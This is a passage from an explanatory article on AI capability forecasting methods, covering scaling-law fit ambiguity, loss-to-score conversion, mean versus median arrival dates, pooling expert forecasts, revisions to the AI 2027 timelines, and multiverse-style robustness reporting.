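Some ambiguity remains even with a better search. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard procedure to four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. They extended these fits to 300 times the largest run's compute. The fits' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

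Some of that spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But on artificial data, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore propose reporting the whole range of forecasts from near-best fits. Their program divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error possible in each box, and discards boxes that cannot contain a near-best fit. Calculating guaranteed ranges this tight for the full five-constant formula still requires too much computation.

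A forecast can be accurate even when the same data could have produced very different ones. One of the four data sets comes from Delphi, a family of models from the open project Marin. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team published a loss forecast in advance for a run with 300 times the compute, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

The choice of training runs can narrow the range. If every run has 20 tokens per parameter and α equals β, the formula becomes

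L = E + (A + B/20^α)/N^α

The data then determine only the bracket as a whole, so the law can't predict what happens at another ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested laws fitted to runs that lacked this variety. On runs with other ratios, Hoffmann's formula had an average R² of 0.78 and Kaplan's 0.50.

*Skaling* (2026) changes the formula by combining Hoffmann's exponents with Kaplan's assumption that model size and data interact. Fitted to a sparse selection of runs from one data set, the combined formula had about a sixth of the error of Hoffmann's on the most distant runs. Fitted to the full data set, its error on those runs was only 6% lower than Hoffmann's.

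### From loss to task scores

Loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Forecasters typically use compute to predict a model's loss on a benchmark's questions, then convert that loss into a score, often with an S-shaped curve. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this method.

The second step can magnify errors from the first. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 27% to 73% as its loss falls by 0.2. An error of 0.05 in the predicted loss then changes the predicted accuracy by 12 percentage points when accuracy is 50%, but by about 3 points when it is 5%.

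Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. They counted improvement as predictable only if scores fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a sudden jump counts as a failure even if an S-shaped curve could describe it afterwards.

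They also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a question-answering benchmark, one training data set seemed better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that loss tracks capability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the model's size or design changes. A scaling law is therefore safer to use within one family of models than for comparing developers who use different data.

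Forecasts within a family can be very accurate. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicted 17 task scores separately and combined them into an overall score. Its forecast for a model left out of the fit was 0.384, and the actual score was 0.387. Averaging probably helped, because errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the histories of publicly available models instead of using a fixed formula. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped laws.

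The hardest case is a benchmark on which all the small models score close to zero, because there is no trend to extend. (Exact-match scoring can cause this even when the models are improving.) van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made such benchmarks easier by giving models part of the solution, or by letting a stronger model influence each word of the answer. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as more compute. Leaving aside limits at the top and bottom of the scale, their law is

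accuracy = σ(b₁ · log₁₀ C + b₂ · H + b₃)

where H is the amount of help and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's success curve. The analyst fits the law to small models at every level of help, then sets H to zero and C to the large model's compute.

They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using the Delphi models. The largest model solved 25.9% of the problems. A law fitted to models with at most a thousandth of its compute predicted this score to within 3 percentage points, while a standard law fitted to the same models missed by 13. Adding models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute reduced the standard law's error only to 12 points.

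Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The main results leave out families in which every model already scored above zero, which give a standard law more nonzero scores to fit. The method also needs worked solutions or a stronger model, which may not exist for the tasks forecasters care about most.

Another difficulty is that developers now train models further after the initial run on text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this can shift scores substantially without changing the initial compute, and therefore models the best score attainable with a given amount of compute instead of the average.

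Forecasters can also fit scores to the compute used in the later training, but they again have to choose the shape of the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a straight line with an S-shaped curve, both against the logarithm of compute. Both matched the scores well in the fitted range and diverged only beyond it. The better predictor varied by training run and benchmark.

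## Summarising arrival dates: mean, median, mode and pooled forecasts

A trend with an uncertain slope or shape gives a range of possible arrival dates, and the forecaster has to choose one as the main forecast. The mean, median and mode can be years apart because the distribution of dates is skewed. A milestone that AI hasn't reached yet can't arrive before today, but it could arrive any number of years from now.

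Suppose three forecasters expect a milestone in 2028, 2030 and 2060. The median is 2030 and the mean is 2039. If the third forecaster changes 2060 to 2200, the mean moves to 2086. If the third forecaster answers "never" instead, there is no mean, but the median is still 2030.

The same happens within one person's forecast. Suppose the wait is lognormal, like human completion times, so its median is e^μ and its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). The mode is where the density peaks. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the density is

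−ln t − (ln t − μ)²/(2σ²)

and setting its derivative to zero gives t = e^(μ − σ²). With a median of 4 years and σ = 1, the most likely wait is 1.5 years and the mean is 6.6. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore publish dates five years apart.

Forecasters often put some probability on an event never happening, or happening after the last date the question covers. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition required AI to outperform very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming it happens, the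 experts' median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065.

These experts think AGI is as likely as not to arrive by around 2057, rather than 2050, because an overall chance of 50% is 62.5% of the 80%. The 2057 date is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers. If they had given AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving before 2100, there would have been no such date this century.

A small change in a forecast can also move its median a lot. *METR Time Horizons* explains why a forecast might have two humps. Buying chips at the current pace would become too expensive for AI companies soon after 2030. They could reach AGI before then, but otherwise progress would slow and AGI might take many more years. Suppose a forecaster puts 52% on the years before 2031 and the rest on 2038 or later. The median is about 2030. If the 52% falls to 48%, the median jumps to 2038 or later. The probability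 of each hump is more informative here than any single date.

### Averaging growth rates, waits and stages

Suppose a time horizon must double six times to reach a target, and the doubling time is equally likely to be 3 or 9 months. The wait is then either 18 or 54 months, which averages 36. An analyst could instead average the growth rates, which are 4 and 1.33 doublings a year. The average is 2.67, and at that rate six doublings take 27 months. Averaging the projected horizons in hours gives an even shorter wait of about 21 months, because the faster case makes up most of that average.

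All three calculations are correct, but they measure different quantities. After 27 months, the expected number of doublings is six, but the chance that the horizon has reached the target is only 50%. That chance stays at 50% from month 18 until month 54. For a company deciding when to hire, those two dates are more useful than any of the averages.

Forecasts that add up the durations of several stages have a similar problem. Suppose AI has to pass through two independent stages, and each takes 1 year (40% chance), 2 years (25%) or 6 years (35%).

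| | One stage | Sum over the two stages | Actual figure for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1 year | 2 years | 7 years |
| Median | 2 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| Mean | 3 years | 6 years | 6 years |

The mean times for the stages add up to the mean total time, but the medians and modes don't add up in the same way. If each stage takes its most likely time, the total is 2 years, but there is only a 16% chance that both stages go that quickly. Running a model once with every input at its median gives 4 years, while the median of many simulated runs is 7 years.

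### What "2027" meant in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is named for a year that many readers took to be its central estimate. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the team's most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. They also wrote the story one period at a time, which can produce a faster path than the writers expect overall, as in the two-stage example.

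AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median AGI arrival date of 2027 when drafting of *AI 2027* began in January 2024, and 2028 by the time it was published. It gives Eli Lifland's median as 2031.

The group's new model, released in December 2025 and described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old one. The press treated this as a retreat from 2027. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie wrote that the forecasters now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

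According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers had compared the old mode with the new model's output at median parameters, which is neither a mode nor a median. Some had also attributed the default dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although they came from Lifland's parameters. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or new mode very prominently.

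The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of roughly two and a half years, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, a delay of roughly three and a half. Comparing 2034 with the scenario's 2027 exaggerates the delay to seven years.

The choice of average also affects how closely the scenario appears to match reality. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the scenario's. Averaging by category of prediction gave 58–66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75% (mean) or 84% (median), though they consider this a worse indicator. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would run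 from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, counting from April 2025, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028.

### The November 2026 revision

The forecasts had already begun to move earlier again before November. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (A company with an Automated Coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.) Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier.

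Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their probabilities for AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so some of them still have a median of 2028 or later for that milestone. A headline saying that they have "gone back to 2027" would therefore repeat the earlier confusion.

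They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in the quality of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up of software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
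| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The mean and the median of these dates both fall in the second half of 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the five estimates were independent. The research-judgement method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and two of the other methods can use the same reports from staff about how much AI helps them. The first date gets later when the simulations must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

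Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also thinks forecasters should have made much of this update months earlier, based on what AI companies were already saying about their own progress.

### Three ways to pool probabilities

Forecasts that disagree can be combined in several ways. If three forecasters put the chance that a milestone arrives by 2030 at 1%, 10% and 50%, the average is 20.3% and the median is 10%. The geometric mean of odds is the cube root of the product of the three odds (1/99, 1/9 and 1). This is 0.104, which corresponds to a probability of 9.4%.

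The table shows how each rule reacts when one forecaster changes their answer.

| Forecasts | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| **0.1%**, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 4.6% |
| **0%**, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1%, 10%, **90%** | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |

The average of the forecasters' probabilities is right if exactly one forecaster has the correct model of the world and each is equally likely to be that person. One overconfident sceptic also can't easily drag it down. But Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the average barely changes if a forecaster says 0.1% instead of 1%, even though that makes the event ten times less likely in their view.

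The geometric mean of odds uses that information. It also gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. If the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by 4, the pooled odds are multiplied by 4 too. With the average, updating first gives 38%, while pooling first gives 51%. The drawback of the geometric mean is that a single answer of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%, whatever everybody else answers, as the third row of the table shows. Adamczewski thinks the rule is advisable only if extreme answers should be taken at face value.

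The median resists extreme answers in both directions, but it also ignores a minority who have good reasons for their answers. In the table, it stays at 10% whether the most confident forecaster says 50% or 90%. Taking the median probability in each year gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability. That curve's 50% point is the median of the forecasters' medians, which AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses to summarise its survey.

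The choice of rule affects the late dates most. Suppose the three forecasters with medians of 2028, 2030 and 2060 each expect, at the start of 2026, the same chance of arrival in every remaining year.

| Pooling rule | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2035 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2031 | 2037 |
| Average of probabilities | 2031 | 2052 |

The average, unlike the median, keeps the third forecaster's doubts in the pooled forecast. Anyone who reads only the 50% column would think the rules agree. The choice of pooling rule can also make little difference in published forecasts. While adding a new AGI forecast to an Epoch AI literature review, Atkinson re-pooled the individual forecasts behind it using the geometric mean of odds. This gave a median of 2043, and the results were fairly similar to those of the original pooling.

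### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of this kind dates from October 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers, who each gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then combined the curves by averaging their probabilities in each year.

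Some respondents supplied years for three given probabilities, while the others supplied probabilities for three given years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

The wording of the milestone mattered even more. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. The questions about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

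Adamczewski reanalysed the same answers. He combined tasks and occupations with equal weight, took medians instead of averages, and replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of a person's points.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
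| Adamczewski's method, both together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations instead of the published 2116. The date of 2843 is so late because the average includes forecasts from many people who gave full automation almost no chance for centuries. Averaging years would have been worse, because when people were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating all occupations, their median answer was 70 years and their mean was about 784,000.

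The shape of the fitted curve had little effect on the pooled result, although some of the individual fits were very poor. For one person, the gamma curve turned a 90% chance within 150 years into 99.98%. Adamczewski could not apply the geometric mean of odds to the raw answers because too many people had answered 0% or 100%. When every probability was limited to between 10% and 90%, the method gave a result close to the plain average.

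He has very low confidence that the median is the better rule, but is much more confident that a survey should show the range of opinion. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048. He also recommends giving two dates, such as those for 20% and 80% probability, instead of a single median year. Of the papers he checked that cite the survey, seven gave at least one of its two headline dates, and six of those gave only the earlier date, which is for tasks.

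More recent forecasts differ by decades:

| Forecasters | When asked | Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| The same panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| Participants in the AI Futures Project's survey | 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |

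The Metaculus figure is from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which considers the Metaculus question's definition of AGI flawed. The four rows differ in how they define AGI and in who made the forecasts. For example, people who take part in a survey run by the group behind *AI 2027* probably already think that AGI could come soon. Averaging the rows would mix these different definitions and groups of people.

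*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises the survey for presenting answers about future AI scenarios as probabilities when the question had been worded differently. It also cites the institute's earlier survey on existential risk, in which a change of wording altered people's estimates by a factor of 750,000.

All four forecasts predate METR's assessment of Anthropic, and a survey can become outdated even before it closes. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. METR's figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview came out three days before the survey closed.

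Pooling forecasts cannot remove an error that nearly all forecasters share. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Giving the leaders more weight would have improved a pooled forecast over that period. But this was only one period of unusually fast progress, so any group inclined to expect early dates would have scored well.

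## How to test and report robustness

Each choice described so far can change the predicted arrival date. An analyst can see how much a particular forecast depends on these choices by rerunning the whole analysis with different ones. Social scientists developed methods for this in the 2010s that need only small changes to work for forecasts.

### Multiverses, specification curves and many analysts

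Steegen et al. (2016) call the full set of results from reasonable choices a multiverse. Their example was a published study which reported that, on the fertile days of their cycle, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. The original researchers made five choices when preparing the data, such as which days to count as fertile and whether to count a woman dating one partner as single. Steegen et al. listed alternatives for each choice, many from the original researchers' other papers.

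The options gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations for the first experiment, and 120 remained after Steegen et al. removed the inconsistent ones. The published analysis had a p-value of 0.012, meaning a result this strong would be rare if there were no effect. Only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold. In a second experiment, 88 of 210 did.

A grid of the second experiment's results showed that the definitions of "single" and "fertile" changed the religiosity result a lot, while the rules for excluding participants hardly affected it. Steegen et al. point out that a clearer question about relationships would have cut the first experiment's 120 combinations to 40, which they call deflating the multiverse. A forecaster can likewise use a grid to decide which measurement to improve first.

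Specification-curve analysis is a closely related method. The analyst keeps only specifications that are justified, statistically valid and not redundant, then plots their results in order of size, showing the choices behind each one. The analyst then tests all the results together, for example by repeatedly shuffling the data so that no effect remains, rerunning every specification, and counting how often the results look as strong as the real ones. The first published demonstration covered three findings about racial discrimination and hurricane names, of which one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

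Both methods include only the alternatives the analyst thinks of. For *Many analysts, one data set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues instead gave the same data to 29 teams and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly less likely) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect. The analysts' expertise, prior beliefs and peer ratings of their work did not explain the differences.

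### A procedure for forecasts

1. **State the decision and the quantity it needs.** "When will AI do a month of software work?" is too vague. "When will the best system's 80% time horizon reach 167 hours?" is specific enough. The analyst should also check that human time predicts AI success on the relevant tasks, which is part of Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for time horizons. It does on METR's software tasks, but METR found only a low correlation on video-understanding tasks.
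2. **List the defensible options at each step,** from the pass mark to the shape of the trend, and give a reason for every option left out. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, observe that such choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis.
3. **Fix the main specification before seeing the newest data,** and publish it with a date. This prevents the analyst from choosing whichever specification gives the most striking result. Steegen et al. stress that it doesn't replace the next step, because a preregistered analysis is still only one of many.
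4. **Run every combination,** and record the ones that fail. When *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) ran a multiverse analysis of a text-classification study, one language model failed completely in 36 cases because of poor training settings. Published studies rarely mention such failures.
5. **Report the spread of results beside the sampling interval,** as two separate ranges.
6. **Say which choice moves the result most.**
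7. **Publish the run-level data and the code.** Nguyen and Fithian could test new success curves because METR had published the result of every run. Besiroglu and colleagues had to reconstruct Chinchilla's from a figure.
8. **Log later corrections,** with the date, the reason and the size of the change. METR did this when it corrected its regularisation error.

### The grid for the 12-hour example

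In the running example, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon (12 hours) has to double 3.8 times to reach one work-month (167 hours), and its 80% horizon (about 1 hour 10 minutes) has to double 7.2 times. With three of the doubling times found in METR's data or reported since, the waits from February 2026 are:

| Required success rate | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
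| 50% | 14 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 80% | 26 months | 31 months | 50 months |

The forecast dates run from April 2027 to April 2030. Compared with the shortest wait, using the slowest doubling time adds 13 months and using the stricter success rate adds 12. Making both changes adds 36 months rather than 25, because the stricter rate requires more doublings and each doubling takes longer at the slower pace. Each change alone nearly doubles the wait, so the two choices matter about equally.

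The required success rate is a different kind of choice because it is part of the question. The top row does not apply to a company that needs 80% reliability, whose range is 26 to 50 months. For a company that can use a system that succeeds half the time, the range is 14 to 27 months. Quoting "14 to 50 months" to either company would make the forecast look less certain than it is.

The bottom row also makes the questionable assumption that the three doubling times, which describe 50% horizons, apply to the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon grew more slowly between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, doubling about every 5 months. At that pace the wait is about three years, well inside the row's range. But the fastest entry, 26 months, may pair an 80% success rate with a growth rate that holds only for 50% horizons.

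A larger grid includes the choices from earlier in the analysis. The next table starts from a main specification with a 50% success rate, METR's published horizon and a straight trend in which the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. It then changes one choice at a time.

| Change | Wait for a work-month | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | – |
| Doubling every 7 months | 27 months | 10 months later |
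| Leaving out public tasks | 20 months | 3 months later |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | 19 months | 3 months later |
| A shared slope for all success curves | 19 months | 2 months later |
| Arithmetic mean of human times | 15 months | 1 month earlier |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 14 months | 3 months earlier |
| Quadratic trend | 14 months | 3 months earlier |

In this table, the doubling time matters most. The shape of the trend would matter far more than it does here if the target were 125 work-years.

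Changing one choice at a time is a useful first check, but the separate effects can't simply be combined. In Barry's figures for METR, the noise correction shortens Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% when each system has its own slope, but by only 6% when all systems share one. Multiplying the separate effects of the shared slope and the noise correction would give a horizon of 5.4 hours, but applying both together gives 7.9 hours. For leaving out the public tasks and correcting for noise, multiplying the effects would give 4.6 hours, but applying both gives 5.3 hours.

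This is why the procedure tests every combination of choices, starting from the original runs. Nine choices with two options each make 512 combinations. METR already runs far more fits than that for its confidence intervals, though a full bootstrap for every combination would take much longer.

Opus 4.6's sampling interval of 5.3 to 66 hours gives waits of 6 to 21 months under the main specification, while the alternatives in the table give 14 to 27 months. Reporting either range alone would be misleading, because sampling error mostly allows for earlier dates and the analysis choices mostly for later ones. The 6-month wait would have ended in August 2026, but the work-week tasks that Faisal reported in November suggest that AI systems had not reached a work-month by then.

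That sampling interval covers only the starting horizon. A full interval would also include the uncertainty in the growth rate, which the analyst can estimate by resampling tasks and systems and refitting the trend each time.

### Objections to running every combination

A grid can hide a good analysis among poor ones. For example, if most of its specifications contained METR's old regularisation error, most of its results would be wrong in the same direction. Steegen et al. accept that listing the options is subjective and that some may be better than others. They recommend including every plausible option, not just the best, but they consider variation across the alternatives uninformative when one option is clearly right. An analyst should therefore drop a specification with a known mistake and report the omission.

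A second person can do some of this screening. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), which studies AI agents as data analysts, an auditor scores each analysis from 0 to 10 on several criteria, including whether it estimates the quantity the researchers specified in advance. Using such a rubric before looking at the results would make it harder to exclude an analysis just because its answer is unwelcome.

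Held-out data can also show which specifications deserve more weight. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, the three doubling times in the grid predict these horizons for February 2026:

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon | Error against METR's 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7.2 hours | 0.7 doublings too low |
| 4.3 months | 6.0 hours | 1.0 doublings too low |
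| 7 months | 4.1 hours | 1.5 doublings too low |

Only the prediction from the 7-month trend falls outside the interval for Opus 4.6. This is a reason to give that trend less weight, but one result isn't enough to discard it. The test also favours the two faster rates, because analysts estimated them after August 2025. A fair test would fix all three rates now and compare their predictions with results from models released in 2027.

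The ranking of specifications can also depend on how the analyst scores the predictions, which is why Nguyen and Fithian used 12 measures. They also plotted a Murphy diagram, which shows each specification's error at every required success rate. If one specification has the lower error at every rate, it scores better under every proper scoring rule (a rule that rewards honest probabilities). If the lines cross, the best specification depends on which success rates matter for the decision.

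Another objection is that the entries in a grid are not independent. At a 50% success rate, the three waits of 14, 16 and 27 months have a median of 16. If an analyst adds two more fits to the long-run data, with doubling times of 6.9 and 7.1 months, the median rises to 26 months, although the new fits contain almost no new information. Agreement among "80% of specifications" also means little, because an analyst can raise that share by adding near-copies of the specifications that agree.

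The analyst can group similar specifications and split a single weight among them, much as METR gives less weight to each task in a large family. If the three long-run fits share a third of the weight, the median returns to 16 months. Deciding which specifications are similar takes judgement, so a report should give both the weighted and unweighted results.

The range of a grid isn't a probability interval. Adding an option can widen the range but never narrow it, so a more careful analyst may report a wider range than a careless one. The right answer can also lie outside the range. All six entries in the first table assume steady exponential growth, so all six would be wrong if growth stopped at 100 hours. Epoch AI similarly describes its sets of best-performing curves as an approximate guide to which fits are close, not a formal test.

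An analyst who wants probabilities has to assign a weight to each trend. With equal weights, the average wait at a 50% success rate is 19 months. Giving the 7-month trend a 10% weight and the other two 45% each lowers the average to 16 months. The weights should reflect each trend's past accuracy and the reasons for expecting it to continue. For example, a forecaster who expects growth in computing power to slow might give the 7-month trend more than 10%, despite its poor recent record.

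Steegen et al. proposed no single number to summarise a multiverse and no threshold for calling a result robust, though they suggested averaging the p-values as a reasonable first step. A forecast usually needs a headline date, which can come from the main specification. The grid then shows how much that date changes under other specifications.

### What reporting standards ask for

Existing standards cover testing and sampling error better than they cover the later analysis of the scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error with every score and accounting for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points for one of Anthropic's models. Accounting for the groups raised it to 1.34.

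Miller also recommends comparing two systems question by question, because some questions are hard for both and the shared difficulty cancels out. This helps when estimating growth rates, which depend on differences between systems. But all of Miller's formulas assume the analyst has already decided how to score and average the answers.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, go further. Their standard covers AI developers' reports on whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. Several of its criteria would also suit forecasts:

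- a brief reason for the choice of summary statistic
- an uncertainty measure and the number of runs
- results under other testing conditions, such as different tools or safeguards
- evidence that would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered it in advance
- predictions of near-term performance
- notable disagreements about what the results mean

The alternative conditions concern how developers test a model, not how they analyse the results, so a developer could meet every criterion while reporting results from only one pass mark, one average and one curve. McCaslin and colleagues say the standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation or its interpretation, and think extending it to other subjects would be fairly simple.

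The 2026 documents have similar limits. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. It asks evaluators who refine their test procedure to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This practice would work equally well for changes to an analysis. However, the guidance explicitly excludes the interpretation of results and leaves most of the special problems of testing AI agents to other documents.

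The network's guidance builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on which NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 2026. A separate NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) uses statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is and divide the variation in scores among its sources. NIST illustrates the approach with 22 AI models on three benchmarks and says that the statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. They also make the analyst's assumptions explicit, but the analyst still has to compare them with other reasonable statistical models.

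*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting framework developed from 52 papers and applied to more than 100,000 published results. The framework links each score to its benchmark, subset and metric, so a reader can see what an average contains. The paper leaves decisions made before a run, such as committing to a test plan, to separate preregistration systems.

Their audit shows that current practice is far from producing reproducible forecasts. It found that 96.5% of the results checked lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, and that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half of cases.

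To fit a trend over time, forecasters also need to know exactly which system researchers tested and when. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers in their audit reported the evaluation date, and that 21.2% of those on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for reporting the model version and test settings.

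Li and colleagues' scaling-law checklist comes closest to covering the analysis, because it also includes questions about how the analyst fitted the curve. A capability forecast needs the same details, plus the results under alternative analysis choices.

### A proposed one-page template

The template below is a proposal, not an existing standard. The sample entries are for a company that would give AI systems month-long software projects if half the projects succeeded and staff could check the results.

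| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and quantity | When to start delegating month-long projects: the date when the best 50% time horizon reaches 167 hours |
| Data | METR's suite of 228 tasks; starting point Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| Main specification | METR's success curve and weights; straight trend on a log scale, doubling every 4.3 months |
| When the analyst fixed it | After the results came out, so the forecast is exploratory |
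| Main result | 16 months, or June 2027 |
| Sampling interval | 6 to 21 months, from the starting horizon only |
| Spread across alternatives | 14 to 27 months, changing one choice at a time; full grid not run |
| Most influential choice | The doubling time, which moves the date by up to 10 months |
| Options left out, with reasons | METR's curves from before March 2026, because of the regularisation error |
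| Past accuracy | From GPT-5, the same growth rate predicted 6 hours for February 2026; METR measured 12 |
| Next test | The main specification predicts 83 hours for February 2027; a best horizon still near 40 hours would favour the 7-month trend |
| Data, code and corrections | Links to the runs and scripts, and a dated list of changes |

The sample is meant to show its gaps. Completing the full grid and resampling the growth rate would probably widen both ranges. Readers who return to the forecast later will find the "next test" entry the most useful, because it lets them judge the forecast long before the arrival date.

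### Signs of a fragile forecast

A reader without the data can still look for these warning signs:

- The forecast gives a date for "human-level" work without a required success rate or a definition of the tasks.
- Its interval comes from resampling a single analysis, with no results from alternative ones.
- The analyst chose the start year or the breakpoint after seeing the newest systems.
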